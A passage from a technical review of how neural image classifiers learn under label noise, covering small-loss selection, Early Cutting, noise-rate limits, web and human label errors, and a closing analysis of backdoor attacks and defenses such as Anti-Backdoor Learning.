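Their filter, Early Cutting, reexamines the early-learned examples with a later version of the network, from the epoch at which early stopping would end training. By then the network has learned more about the classes and may contradict a label that it had accepted earlier. Among the earliest-learned two thirds of the selected examples, the filter removes those that meet all three of these conditions:

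- The loss is in the top 10%, so the network now disagrees with the label.
- The confidence in the predicted class is in the top 20%.
- The loss changes little when the pixels change, with a gradient in the lowest 20%. Yuan and colleagues include this condition because difficult clean pictures can also have a high loss and a confident prediction.

The method repeats the selection and filtering steps three times, then trains a new network on the remaining examples. It keeps a share of the data equal to one minus the noise rate, so it needs an estimate of that rate, as Co-teaching does.

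The table shows what the filter adds to selection by learning time. The results are for a ResNet-18 trained on the selected 60% of CIFAR-10, with 40% label noise of each kind.

| Noise | Small-loss selection | Learning-time selection | With Early Cutting | Extra examples removed | Mislabeled among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 83.0% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 98 | 56% |
| Class-dependent | 83.8% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 191 | 95% |
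| Pair-flip | 84.2% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 161 | 46% |
| Instance-dependent | 82.9% | 83.1% | 84.3% | 300 | 91% |

The filter raises accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The smallest gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs elsewhere in the study, which was 0.1 to 0.3 points for this method on CIFAR-10. The 1.2-point gain, with pair-flip noise, is also hard to attribute to removing mislabeled easy examples, because the filter removed only 74 mislabeled pictures and 87 clean ones out of roughly 30,000. Part of that gain may come from chance or from the filter's effect on later rounds of selection.

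The full method's gains are larger. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, it reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the best competitor and 82.8% for cross-entropy. On ImageNet with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 73.3%, compared with 71.4% for Late Stopping and 68.0% for cross-entropy. But it also trains two networks on each other's predictions and averages their weights over time. On the CIFAR-10 task, these additions and other differences in training account for about 6 points, far more than the filter does.

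In the same comparison, Co-teaching got 81.9%, slightly less than plain cross-entropy. The cross-entropy score, like those in the ELR comparisons, probably comes from an early epoch. If so, selecting examples by small loss did no better here than stopping training at the right time.

### Hard correct examples and plausible errors

The findings on mislabeled easy examples support the general objection that selection favors typical examples. Suppose a correctly labeled picture of an unusual cat gets a probability of 0.1 for "cat", and a truck mislabeled "frog" gets 0.1 for "frog". Both have a loss of 2.3, so no loss threshold can keep the cat and drop the truck. An airplane over the sea that is mislabeled "ship" and gets 0.8 for "ship" has a loss of only 0.22 and passes. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) raises the same objection to EL2N, a score based on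 the length of the residual early in training, because ambiguous clean examples and mislabeled ones can both score high.

Li and Wang (2026) measured how much this matters for medical pictures in *Beyond Small-Loss*. They trained small classifiers on the fixed features of large pretrained image networks, using a set of skin photographs in which the largest of eight classes has 54 times as many pictures as the smallest. The loss distributions of clean and mislabeled examples overlapped by 53% to 61%. With 40% class-dependent noise, the 60% of examples with the lowest loss were only 68.4% clean, little better than the 60% expected from a random choice.

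With the same noise, Co-teaching never recognized three of the rare classes, including one type of skin cancer. Its overall accuracy was still 68.1% because it did well on the common classes, but the average of its eight per-class accuracies was 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for ordinary training. Co-teaching probably dropped examples of the rare classes early because their losses were high, and then never learned enough about those classes to lower the losses. This did not happen on a more balanced set of blood-cell pictures, or on the skin photographs with symmetric noise, where Co-teaching beat ordinary training.

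Li and Wang recommend keeping the examples whose label matches the network's prediction, because this rule depends less on the kind of noise and does not require knowing the noise rate. But when both rules selected the same number of examples, the small-loss rule had higher precision, at 95.2% against 82.2% with symmetric noise and 82.2% against 79.2% with class-dependent noise. Their results are stronger evidence against selecting by loss when many classes are rare and label errors follow a pattern than against the small-loss rule in general.

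Some recent studies measure how many hard correct examples a method discards. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) defines hard clean examples as correctly labeled ones whose loss is above the training set's median. It reports how many of these a method keeps, alongside the precision and recall of its selection. Precision alone can mislead because a method can achieve high precision by selecting only the most typical examples.

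### Relabeling, later selection and several rounds

One reply to the objection is to keep the suspected examples and replace their labels, as DivideMix does. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a fixed selection, training once on the selected examples alone and once with the rest added as unlabeled data. On CIFAR-10, adding the unlabeled data raised accuracy from 90.3% to 95.8% at 50% symmetric noise and from 90.7% to 95.5% at 40% instance-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by about 6 points in both cases. The second training procedure also uses mixup, so the unlabeled examples may account for only part of the gain.

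Relabeling helps less with the hardest examples, because their new labels come from the same networks that flagged them as unusual. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) presents relabeling as the answer to selection's shortcomings, but lists confirmation bias, in which a network trains on its own mistakes, as a weakness of DivideMix. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods on seven medical datasets and found that the methods lost much of their accuracy under heavy or real-world noise. Their proposed remedy, a separate selection threshold for each class and two changes to the training loss, improved DivideMix-type methods on datasets with real labeling errors.

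A second approach is to select examples later, when the network has had time to learn the difficult clean ones. Late Stopping does this, and in Yuan and colleagues' runs with 40% instance-dependent noise it beat cross-entropy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. But waiting also lets the network fit more wrong labels, and those it fitted early stay in the selected set unless a check such as Early Cutting removes them. Yuan and colleagues warn that their own filter, Early Cutting, could confuse these mislabeled examples with correct examples of rare classes when noise is severe or class sizes are very unequal.

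The third reply is to remove a few examples at a time, so that later decisions use a network trained on cleaner data. *Step-E* (2025) drops high-loss examples in stages during training. On the human labels for CIFAR-100, it beat ordinary training by more than 7 points and also did better than removing the examples all at once. But extra rounds do not always help much. Early Cutting reached 69.5% on CIFAR-100 with one round and 69.9% with three, while training time rose from 9 hours to 15.

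*Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) cleans data in rounds without relying on the order in which examples are fitted. It first removes the worse half of the suspected examples, then repeats until the cross-validation error, measured on parts of the data held out in turn, stops falling. This stopping rule can miss errors that follow a pattern. If people regularly label airplanes over the sea as ships, a model can predict those labels from the other mislabeled airplanes, so keeping them does not raise the cross-validation error.

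## How much label noise, and of what kind, the ordering withstands

Early stopping, ELR and example selection all rely on a phase of training in which the network predicts the true class for most mislabeled examples. Whether this phase occurs depends on how many labels are wrong and how the errors are distributed. With 80% of labels wrong, a network can still learn the right classes if the errors are spread over many classes, but if the mislabeled examples of a class all have the same wrong label, it learns that label.

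### The counting rule

Suppose a network cannot yet tell a group of pictures apart, so it gives them all the same probabilities $p$. If $q_c$ is the share of the group's labels that are class $c$, the group's average residual for that class is $p_c - q_c$. Training on the group therefore settles where the network's probabilities match the label shares. In the earlier example with 60 correct and 40 wrong labels, this happened when the probability of the correct class reached 0.6. The network's top prediction is then the group's most common label.

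So the shared pattern wins if the true label is more common than each of the others, even if most labels are wrong. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over $m$ other classes, this requires

$$1-\varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon}{m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Symmetric noise over $K$ classes has $m = K-1$, so its limit is $(K-1)/K$.

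| Where the errors go | Limit on the noise rate |
|---|---|
| One other class | 50% |
| Two other classes, evenly | 66.7% |
| Three other classes, evenly | 75% |
| All nine others (ten classes, symmetric) | 90% |
| All 99 others (100 classes, symmetric) | 99% |

When experimenters draw random labels from all the classes, including the true one, the true label stays slightly more common than any other until every label is random. If a wrong label becomes more common than the true one, a network learns the wrong answer, as Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron did when every MNIST label was wrong.

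Results on CIFAR-100 show how much the distribution of errors matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on two kinds of label noise, one that drew replacement labels at random from all 100 classes and one that replaced a label with the class after the true one. They also trained a linear classifier on the hidden features of a network trained with DivideMix, using clean labels for 10% of the data.

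| Labels replaced | Ordinary training | DivideMix | Linear classifier on DivideMix's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, random class | 11.5% | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| 40%, next class | 45.2% | 55.2% | 74.8% |
| 80%, next class | 7.4% | 0.2% | 76.1% |

When 80% of the labels in each class are moved to the next class, the wrong label outnumbers the true one by four to one. DivideMix then got 0.2% of the test pictures right, less than the 1% expected from guessing, because it had learned the wrong name for almost every class. Its features still separated the classes well, and a linear classifier trained on them with some clean labels reached 76.1%. The clean labels were necessary because the features alone are not enough to determine which name belongs to which class.

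The counting rule predicts which class the network favors while it responds to shared patterns, but not whether the network later memorizes the wrong labels. On MNIST with 80% symmetric noise, the true label was 2.25 times as common as any other, yet the same perceptron memorized the wrong labels by the end of training.

### Errors that repeat on similar pictures

The same count applies within any group of pictures that the network learns to treat alike, which can be much smaller than a class. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cats in a training set are labeled "dog". The noise rate among cats is 20%, well below every limit in the table. But if 250 of the cats look somewhat like dogs, and 160 of the errors are among them, the wrong label outnumbers the right one in that group by 160 to 90.

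The network may still call these cats "cat" at first. In the earlier model with one weight for each feature, the shared cat feature starts with a net pull of $0.5 \times (800-200) = 300$, and the feature of looking like a dog starts with a pull of $0.5 \times (160-90) = 35$ in the other direction. A feature found in only one picture starts with a pull of 0.5. So the network learns to mislabel the group more slowly than it learns the class, but up to 70 times as fast as it memorizes a single scattered error.

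Once it has learned the group's error, the network gives the dog-like cats a probability of about 0.64 for "dog". Those labeled "dog" have a loss of 0.45 and those labeled "cat" a loss of 1.02, so the small-loss rule would keep the 160 wrong labels and drop the 90 correct ones. The network would also classify new dog-like cats as dogs, because it has learned a rule that the labels support. The mislabeled easy examples of Yuan and colleagues, such as the airplane over the sea labeled "ship", may be such cases.

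In human labels, a wrong label can be the most common one for a whole class. When Wei and colleagues had workers label CIFAR-100, 40.2% of the labels were wrong, far below the 99% limit for symmetric noise. But the errors for most classes fell mainly into fewer than four other classes, and for "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar" the most common label was a wrong one. The "streetcar" and "man" classes have 500 pictures each, but workers used "streetcar" about 200 times and "man" more than 750 times. Under the counting rule, a network trained on these labels should learn the wrong name for most streetcars in its first epochs, and no method based on the network's own early predictions could correct that.

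### A hundred random labels for each clean one

Networks withstand symmetric noise better than any other kind, and can tolerate a great deal of it if there is enough data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested this by keeping all the clean examples and adding $\alpha$ randomly labeled ones for each. Most other experiments corrupt part of a fixed training set, so more noise also means fewer clean examples.

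The random labels come from all the classes, including the true one. With $K = 10$ classes and $\alpha = 100$ random labels for each correct label, the true class gets on average 11 of every 101 labels, and each wrong class gets 10. In general, the true label is $1 + K/\alpha$ times as common as any other.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean one | Noise rate | True label against each other label | Test accuracy |
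|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89.1% | 11 to 10 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 81.8% | 2 to 1 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83.3% | 201 to 1 | 70% (true class among top five predictions) |

These results are for the best network in each case. On MNIST that was a four-layer convolutional network, while a perceptron without hidden layers reached only 40% accuracy at the same noise rate. Larger networks generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

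Rolnick and colleagues built these sets by repeating each picture many times with new random labels. Memorization is less useful here because each picture's labels contradict each other. If a network stored all 101 labels of every digit and predicted the most common one, it would give the true class for only about one training digit in six. A network can reach 91% accuracy only by combining labels from many different digits.

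Reusing images might also have made the task easier than using new ones would have. To check, Rolnick and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 2,500 clean digits, adding random labels either to the same digits or to others from MNIST. The results were almost identical. The check covers only moderate values of $\alpha$, since MNIST doesn't have enough digits for 100 new ones per clean example.

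They also tested noise that favors particular classes. With 20 noisy labels per clean one on MNIST, they gradually raised the frequency of one wrong label until it was as common as the true label. Accuracy stayed close to that for uniform noise until the two labels were almost equally common, as the counting rule predicts. Whether the favored wrong class was easily confused with the true one made little difference, though accuracy was slightly lower when they chose the favored class at random.

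### Why the signal is weak near the limit

Near the limit, the true label's lead is so small that chance can easily reverse it. Take ten classes with $\alpha = 100$ and a group of 1,010 labels. The true class is expected to get 110 labels and each wrong class 100, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 14.5. Each of the nine wrong classes will therefore be ahead of the true one about a quarter of the time. With 101,000 labels, the expected lead is 1,000 and its standard deviation about 145, so the true class is almost certain to come out ahead.

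With $n$ clean examples in a group, the expected lead over a given wrong class is $n$. Divided by its standard deviation, this is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+2\alpha/K}}$$

To keep the lead equally reliable, the number of clean examples must grow in proportion to $1+2\alpha/K$, which is nearly proportional to $\alpha$ once $\alpha$ is large compared with the number of classes. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues' network needed about 2,000 clean examples at $\alpha=10$ and 10,000 at $\alpha=50$. Including the noisy examples, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000. The number of clean examples increased by a factor of 5, in rough agreement with the predicted factor of 3.7.

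One reason the network needs more data than the formula suggests may be that SGD computes each gradient from a small batch. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so with clean labels the residual for the true class is −0.9. With $\alpha=100$ the average residual is $0.1 - 11/101$, or about −0.009, which is 101 times smaller. The average gradient still points in the same direction, but the random labels in each batch add fluctuations that do not shrink with the average. A batch of 128 examples contains on average only 1.3 from the clean set.

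Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a reduction of the effective batch size. On MNIST, larger batches made a small convolutional network more robust to noise. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy then did not fall as $\alpha$ rose. Smaller steps help too, because the fluctuations of successive batches partly cancel before the weights have moved far. On CIFAR-10, the best step size for clean labels made training unstable once they added label noise.

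At $\alpha=100$, even a perfectly trained network would separate the classes only slightly. Its probabilities should settle at 0.109 for the true class and 0.099 for each of the others, a difference in scores of $\ln 1.1$, or about 0.1. A small error in what the network has learned can therefore change its top prediction.

On a fixed dataset, the shortage of clean examples therefore lowers accuracy long before the noise reaches the counting limit. With 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the true label is still more than twice as common as any other, but only 1,000 of the 5,000 pictures in each class are labeled correctly. Yuan and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached only 37.5% accuracy there at its best epoch, and even ELR misclassified 70% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures at this nominal noise rate. Rolnick and colleagues kept 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a similar noise rate because they added noisy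 examples to the full clean set. Their network and training settings also differed, but they tested this directly and found that losing clean examples does more damage than adding noisy ones.

### A proof for unlimited data

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that the limit of $(K-1)/K$ can be reached with enough data. Their argument also covers ambiguous pictures, for which even a perfect classifier can only give probabilities. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that picture $x$ truly belongs to class $k$, and $q_k(x)$ the probability that its label names class $k$. Under symmetric noise,

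$$q_k(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{K\varepsilon}{K-1}\right)p_k(x)$$

The factor in parentheses is positive below the limit, so the most probable label is also the most probable true class. With ten classes and 80% noise, a picture that is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4 gets the label "cat" with probability 0.156 and "dog" with probability 0.133. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.022.

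A method is called consistent if it learns the label probabilities correctly in the limit of unlimited data. Such a method will then classify as well as the best possible classifier, without knowing the noise rate. Earlier work had shown that certain neural networks are consistent, and Priebe and colleagues combined those results with the formula. In their simulations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks fell slowly until symmetric noise reached about 90%. When all errors went to the next class, accuracy fell slowly only until noise reached about 50%.

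The theorem has no rate, so it cannot be used to work out how many examples a network needs at a given noise level. It also assumes consistency, which excludes much of what happens in practice. For example, a network that has memorized a wrong label gives it a probability close to 1, which is a poor estimate of how often similar pictures get that label. For networks with more weights than training examples, the consistency result that Priebe and colleagues cite requires a particular starting point, step size and number of training steps. So the claim that networks need no protection against noise applies to networks whose training has already been set up to avoid harmful memorization. The simulations did not enforce these conditions, which suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary but does not show which ones matter.

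The proof also depends on the noise being symmetric. Suppose 40% of cats have the label "dog" and every dog has the correct label. The counting rule is satisfied for clear pictures, since 60% of the labels on cats are correct. But a picture that is a cat with probability 0.7 has the label "cat" with probability only $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so a network that has learned the label probabilities perfectly calls it a dog. It says "cat" only if the probability of a cat is above 0.83. Priebe and colleagues quote an older result for two classes with noise rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, in which the lowest possible error rate grows by the factor

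$$1+\frac{2\,|\alpha-\beta|}{1-2\max(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here the factor is at most 5, and it reaches 5 only if all the uncertain pictures lie where the shift in the boundary adds the most errors. When every picture's class is clear, the lowest possible error rate is zero and the shift adds no errors.

The early-stopping theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak tolerates far less noise than this, but it holds for finite data and for errors that an adversary chooses.

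### Errors collected from the web

Artificial label noise can be set to any rate, but it differs from the errors in real datasets, which usually come with one unknown noise rate. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built training sets with real errors at ten controlled rates between 0% and 80%. They searched Google Images using class names and example pictures, and had three to five workers judge whether each of the 212,588 pictures found matched its class. They then replaced a chosen share of the pictures in two clean datasets with pictures the workers had rejected. The datasets were Mini-ImageNet, with 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, and Stanford Cars, with 196 car models and only 8,144 training pictures.

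For comparison, they made versions with symmetric noise at the same ten rates. These versions change the labels of some pictures, whereas the web versions replace the pictures and keep the labels.

They trained Inception-ResNet-v2, a large image network, on each set, starting either from random weights or from weights already trained on ImageNet (fine-tuning). The table gives the best and the final test accuracy of plain training at 40% label noise.

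| Dataset and training | Symmetric, best | Symmetric, final | Web, best | Web, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |

Web errors reduced final accuracy less than symmetric noise did in all four settings, and the difference grew with the noise rate. At 80% noise on Mini-ImageNet, the fine-tuned network's accuracy peaked at about 76% with both kinds of noise, but ended at 19.7% with symmetric noise and 64.6% with web errors. On Stanford Cars with web errors, final accuracy was almost as high as peak accuracy at every noise rate.

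The web pictures might have looked different from the original ones, which would have made the errors easy to recognize. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a version in which all the pictures, correctly and incorrectly labeled, came from the web. The drop in accuracy was again much smaller than with symmetric noise.

### Whether the network learns patterns first on web errors

Jiang and colleagues took the drop from best to final accuracy as a sign of how much the network learned before it began to memorize. Since the drop was small for web errors, they suggested that networks may not learn patterns first on this kind of noise, at least when the classes are as similar as car models. They attributed this to the unlimited range of classes that the wrong pictures come from, which makes it hard for a network to find meaningful patterns.

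A simpler explanation is that the drop also depends on how much damage the errors do once the network has fitted them. Many of the mislabeled web pictures belong to none of the listed classes. Those labeled "ladybug", for example, include flies and other insects that Mini-ImageNet doesn't cover. Learning to label a fly as a ladybug doesn't lower a network's accuracy on a test without flies. With symmetric noise, every mislabeled picture shows one of the tested classes, so fitting its label can change predictions for test pictures that resemble it.

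Experiments with artificial noise support this explanation. Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labeled pictures from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell only about half as much as when the added pictures came from CIFAR-10. When they added randomly labeled images of random pixels, accuracy did not fall. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger networks likewise memorized randomly labeled automobiles without losing accuracy on cats and dogs.

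Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) compared kinds of label noise more systematically in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*. They chose 100 ImageNet classes, shrank the pictures to 32 or 64 pixels a side, and created wrong examples by either changing the label to another of the 100 classes or replacing the picture with one from the other 900. The errors were either uniform or followed the mistakes that trained networks make on ImageNet, so that similar classes were confused more often.

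The table gives the best accuracy of training with mixup, which is not designed for wrong labels, on the 64-pixel pictures.

| Noise | Wrong label from the 100 classes | Wrong picture from the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 40% | 69.9% | 73.9% |
| Uniform, 80% | 49.2% | 59.5% |
| Between similar classes, 30% | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| Between similar classes, 50% | 58.1% | 69.4% |

Pictures from outside the 100 classes did less harm in every row. Ortego and colleagues found that outside pictures resembling the labeled class did the least harm overall, and suggest that they may even help the network form useful features. They saw the same behavior on WebVision, where most of the mislabeled pictures they detected came from outside the listed classes and accuracy fell little by the end of training.

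Jiang and colleagues' results also give evidence against using the drop to measure the order of learning. When they trained on Stanford Cars from scratch with 30% symmetric noise, accuracy barely dropped, from 62.7% at its best to 62.6% at the end, though it was about 28 points lower than with clean labels. The near absence of a drop is weak evidence that the network did not learn patterns first, because counts of clean and mislabeled examples on other datasets show the usual order under symmetric noise. Small training sets with many similar classes may leave the network little to learn before it starts to overfit.

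The training losses give a more direct test, because they show which examples a network has fitted. Ortego and colleagues compared the losses of clean and mislabeled examples after 40 epochs. For all four kinds of noise, mislabeled examples tended to have higher losses, even when the pictures came from outside the 100 classes. The losses of the two groups overlapped much more when pictures were mislabeled as similar classes, and the small-loss rule worked poorly there. So networks seem to fit clean examples first with errors like those from the web, but by a narrower margin than with symmetric noise. This is still indirect evidence about real web errors, because Ortego and colleagues generated their noise artificially. Jiang and colleagues published their pictures with the workers' judgments, so someone could use them to count the fitted clean and wrong examples separately.

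Their advice on early stopping holds under either explanation. When the best and final accuracy differ by less than a percentage point, as on Stanford Cars with label errors from the web, stopping at the best epoch improves accuracy very little.

Methods designed for wrong labels also help less with web errors. Jiang and colleagues developed MentorMix, which gives low-loss examples more influence and blends pictures as mixup does. On Mini-ImageNet with 50% noise, trained from scratch, it raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points with symmetric noise but by only 2.4 with web errors. One reason may be that a picture from outside the listed classes has no correct label to recover. Results from Ortego and colleagues' method, which detects wrong labels and replaces them with predictions, support this. With 80% uniform noise on 32-pixel pictures, it reached 61.8% accuracy when the mislabeled pictures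 belonged to the 100 classes and 54.1% when they came from outside. Mixup, however, did worse with mislabeled pictures from the 100 classes (38.9%) than with those from outside (47.4%).

### Errors made by people

The pictures that people mislabel usually do belong to one of the listed classes, so fitting the wrong labels affects test accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 labels of Wei and colleagues, the errors also concentrate on certain pictures. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the pictures and were all right on 59.79%, so they chose the same wrong label on the remaining 0.48%, about 240 pictures. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would have happened on only about three pictures.

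To isolate the effect of such concentration, Wei and colleagues generated artificial class-dependent noise with the same transition matrix as the human labels. They trained a ResNet-34 on both versions and tracked which pictures it assigned to some class with a probability above 95%. The network became confident in wrong answers more easily on the human labels. The researchers attribute this to workers making more of their errors on misleading or ambiguous pictures.

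They call this memorization, but some of it may be ordinary learning. If people often label a certain kind of truck as an automobile, a network can learn to predict that label for new trucks of that kind without memorizing any individual picture. Baygorrea and Gomes's correction for accidental matches would remove part of this effect, but it compares pictures only by class, so it would miss errors that depend on a truck's appearance.

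The difference also shows in test accuracy. The table gives each method's accuracy on the artificial noise minus its accuracy on the human labels, so a positive number means the human labels were harder. Forward correction adjusts the network's predictions with an estimated transition matrix before computing the loss.

| Method | CIFAR-10, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10, "worst" labels (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong) |
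|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.4 points | 9.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Forward correction | 4.3 points | 7.1 points | −0.1 points |
| ELR | −0.8 points | −1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| DivideMix | 0.0 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

Forward correction loses almost as much as cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, probably because a single matrix per dataset cannot describe errors that differ between pictures of the same class. ELR did slightly better on the human labels than on the artificial ones, but this may be chance, since its accuracy on the "worst" labels varied by about a point between runs. But concentrated errors also leave the rest of each class cleaner. In the example with 1,000 cats, only 40 of the 750 ordinary cats had a wrong label, about 5%. A network could learn what a typical cat looks like more easily from these than if the errors were scattered across the class at a rate of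 20%.

On CIFAR-100, the human labels were hardly harder to learn from than the artificial ones for cross-entropy and most other methods. This may be partly because, for about half of the 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found no significant dependence of the label errors on the individual picture. The transition matrix also carries the worst problem over to the artificial labels. If most streetcars have the wrong label in the human data, most do in the artificial data too, and the network learns the wrong name from either.

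At a nominal noise rate of 80%, the network of Yuan and colleagues was much less accurate at its best epoch when the noise was generated to depend on each picture, which concentrates the errors, than when it was symmetric. Only about a fifth of the labels are correct at that rate, so a wrong class can become the most common label in a group of similar pictures by attracting just over a quarter of the group's errors.

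## Cases in which wrong labels are fitted first or correct ones last

How early a network fits a label depends on how simple and widely shared the pattern behind the label is, whether or not the label is correct. A network can fit a wrong label early if many examples share the same error and a simple feature, and it can fit a correct label late if no other example supports it.

### Planted examples

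When people mislabel similar pictures in the same way, the wrong label can become the most common one in a small group. In a backdoor attack, an attacker causes this deliberately by adding a marker to some of the training pictures and labeling them all as one target class. A network trained on them classifies ordinary pictures normally but assigns any picture with the marker to the target class.

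In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Yige Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how early a network learns such examples. They made nine versions of CIFAR-10, applying a different published attack to 10% of the training pictures in each, and trained a small residual network on each version. With every attack, the average loss fell faster on the planted examples than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. With six attacks, the loss on the planted examples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell somewhat more slowly with two attacks that work through the network's internal features. The more often an attack succeeded at test time, the faster the network had learned it.

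The counting rule explains why the clean majority gives no protection here. All the marked pictures have the same label, so no other label competes with the target class within that group. Suppose an attacker marks 500 pictures of each CIFAR-10 class and labels all 5,000 "airplane". An untrained network gives each class a probability of 0.1, so the marked pictures exert a total pull of $0.9 \times 5{,}000 = 4{,}500$ on the weight that links the marker to "airplane". A feature shared by all cats would start with a net pull of about 4,000 toward "cat". The two pulls are similar, but the marker is much the same in every marked picture, while real cats look different from one another. Li and colleagues make the related point that ordinary classes contain difficult pictures that take several epochs to learn, whereas a marker has to be easy to learn or the attack fails.

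With only 250 marked pictures, the pull on the marker's weight would be 225, about a twentieth of the pull on the cat feature. That is still 250 times the pull from a single scattered error, so the network would learn the marker long before it memorized individual wrong labels.

In three of the nine attacks, all the labels are correct. The attacker marks only pictures that already belong to the target class and relies on the network to associate the marker with that class. The loss on these marked pictures also fell faster than the loss on the rest of the training set. Since their labels were correct, the faster fall came from the marker, not from false labels.

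Methods that rely on early learning should therefore fail on planted examples. Early stopping would come too late if the network learns the marker within two epochs. The targets in ELR would incorporate the predictions that the marker causes, and the small-loss rule would select the planted examples as clean.

### A defense that distrusts low losses

Li and colleagues used the speed of learning to build a two-stage defense. In the first stage, training lowers an example's loss when it is above 0.5 and raises it when it is below 0.5, that is, when the network gives the label a probability above 0.61. This holds most clean examples near the threshold, while many planted ones still drop below it. The program then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the second stage, it trains normally on the other 99% and raises the loss on the 1%.

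Such a small set can be enough because the planted examples all link the same marker to the same class, so weakening that link on some of them weakens it for the rest, including those that remain in the 99%. The researchers report that this worked even when half of the training data was planted. Across ten attacks, they found that the resulting networks classified ordinary pictures almost as accurately as networks trained on clean data, and that the markers succeeded about as often as random guessing would. They argue that deleting the low-loss examples would not work as well, because some planted examples keep a high loss and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 planted examples.

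The defense treats the examples with the lowest loss as suspect, while the small-loss rule treats them as clean. On CIFAR-10 with scattered errors and no planted examples, the defense would make the network unlearn about 500 of the easiest pictures, most of them clean. A user therefore has to know which kind of error to expect and cannot tell from the losses alone.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later comparison of many attacks and defenses, reports exceptions to the fast learning. It tracks the losses of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for several attacks, marker strengths and shares of planted examples. In most cases the loss fell much faster on planted examples than on clean ones, and stronger markers or a larger share of planted examples widened the gap. But with one simple attack, the training loss on planted examples was sometimes no lower than on clean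 ones. The marker still worked on test pictures, and did so more often than the network classified ordinary pictures correctly.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the random image changes used in training sometimes cut off the small marker. A planted picture without its marker is an ordinary mislabeled picture, so its loss stays high. Li and colleagues trained without such changes because the changes weaken the attacks, so their setup favored fast learning of the planted pictures.

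The defense also depends on how many examples the attacker plants. Against one attack that leaves the labels correct, all 500 pictures the defense set aside were planted when the attacker had planted 10% of the training set, but all 500 were clean at 5%, so the second stage could not remove the backdoor. This is probably because the attack marks only pictures of the target class, which has 5,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. At 10%, every picture in the class would carry the marker, but at 5% half would not, and the network would also have to learn the class's ordinary features.

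### Labels flipped by choice

An attacker who can change labels but not pictures cannot add a marker and must use similarities that already exist. We can infer little about this case from the loss curves for marked pictures. The early-stopping theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak covers it, with a limit of 25% wrong labels in each cluster of similar inputs when there are two classes.

A low overall noise rate doesn't protect every cluster, because the limit applies to each one separately. An attacker can make a wrong label the most common one among 100 similar pictures by flipping 51 labels, about 0.1% of a training set of 50,000. Under the counting rule, a network that can distinguish this group from the other pictures should learn the wrong label for it, though more slowly than it learns the main classes. The same 51 flips scattered over the whole set would have little effect.

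In the closest experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that mislabeled easy examples do more damage than other errors. Those errors were random, so an attacker who searched for the worst ones could probably do more harm with the same number of flipped labels. But the experiment did not include such a search, and it does not show how early a network would fit labels chosen this way.

Another kind of guarantee holds for any choice of flips. Call a training method stable if changing one training example changes the probability of any prediction by at most $\gamma$. Changing $k$ examples then changes it by at most $k\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the method classifies a certain picture correctly in 90% of training runs. An attacker then needs at least 40 changes to bring this down to 50%. But Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a stable method also cannot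 memorize correct labels. In this example, one true label can also change the probability of a prediction by at most 1 percentage point, and some inputs have only a single training example to support them.

### Rules that are hard to learn

In photographs, features such as fur or wings link many examples of a class from the first training steps, but arithmetic has no such features. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Linyu Liu and Pinyan Lu trained networks on pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The correct label is the remainder when the pair's sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and Liu and Lu gave between 30% and 80% of these training pairs a wrong label, drawn uniformly from the 112 other remainders.

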